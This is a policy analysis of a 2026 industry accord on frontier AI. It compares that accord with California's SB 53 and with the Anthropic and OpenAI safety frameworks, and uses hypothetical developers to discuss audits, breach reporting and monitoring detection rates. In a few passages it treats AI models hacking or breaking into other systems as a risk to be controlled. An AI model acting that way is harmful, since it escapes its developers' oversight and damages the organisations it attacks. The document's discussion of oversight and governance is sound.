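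The government could also do the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June critique of a different proposal, argues that this could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers. A single government assessor would probably apply the same criteria to Cedar and Elm, but it would need enough staff to keep up with every release. Under the proposal the institute was reviewing, a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would have provided little protection.

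### The case for starting without common standards

On the day of the signing, the vice president said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework a positive step in many ways and says it could lead to a standard for self-regulation. The signatories disagree about how close they are to such a standard. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility".

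There is a good argument for trying controls before writing a common standard. Nobody has much experience auditing whether a developer can stop its own models from hacking, so a standard written by January would largely be guesswork. If six companies try different controls, they may learn which ones work. The European standards bodies spent years on common texts and still missed their deadlines. Meanwhile, no provider of a résumé screener had to show anyone its test results.

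Failures of this kind also tend to come to light, since an organization may notice and complain if a model breaks into its system. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force is setting up a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force could compare those reports with the audits, much as insurers compared companies' insurance claims with their security controls. If Elm passed its audit and then reported far more break-ins than Cedar, the task force would have good evidence against Elm's standard.

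This works only if the companies keep comparable records. Cedar and Elm would at least need to define an attempt the same way and report their detection rates along with their results. The four commitments include neither requirement, and under them the auditor's findings go to the board committee rather than the public. The argument is also much weaker for biological and chemical risks, as it is for other safeguards against rare catastrophes.

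The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for settling how the government should handle AI. The window closes on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the companies' standards are due. Officials may have seen the standards by then, but they are unlikely to have seen many completed audits.

The Accord creates no legal duties and sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump calls it "morally binding". The text leaves room for turning the measures into law later, though the task force discussed no new rules at its first meeting.

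### What California asks developers to incorporate

California already has a binding law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it exactly a year before the Accord, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Such risks include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

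The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name the standards. A regulator can check that the framework has a passage on them, but a developer could fill that passage with security and management standards and still have no standard to cite on how often its safeguards fail.

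| Subject | What a developer could incorporate now | What it would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | SP 800-53 controls on access and encryption | How capable a thief to plan for |
| Keeping models out of other systems | SP 800-53 controls on least privilege and network boundaries | What share of attempts its monitoring must catch |
| Help with weapons | NIST's draft guidance on misuse and on measuring uplift | How much help is too much |
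| Alignment | Published research methods and general guidance on testing | Which tests to use, and the pass mark |
| Governance | ISO/IEC 42001 and established internal audit practice | Who can stop a release |

Two developers' policies in force when California passed the law followed the same pattern. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic listed SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 42001 among the guidance it would align its security with where appropriate. For misuse, it relied mainly on its own threat analysis and on red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards.

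Anthropic and OpenAI also set different thresholds. Anthropic required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its "High" threshold at a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A model that could teach a novice to make a known toxin but not to spread it might meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. An auditor would need to know which company's threshold to apply, and neither company quantified "significantly" or "meaningful".

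OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An auditor would therefore have to check which requirements applied on the day of a release and whether OpenAI met them.

SB 53 could give the Accord's standards some legal force. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. If Cedar put its 90% detection rate in its framework, the rate could become an enforceable promise. Elm could do the same with its 5% sample, which would be an easier promise to keep. Because of the possible penalties, a cautious lawyer might advise both companies to leave these numbers out.
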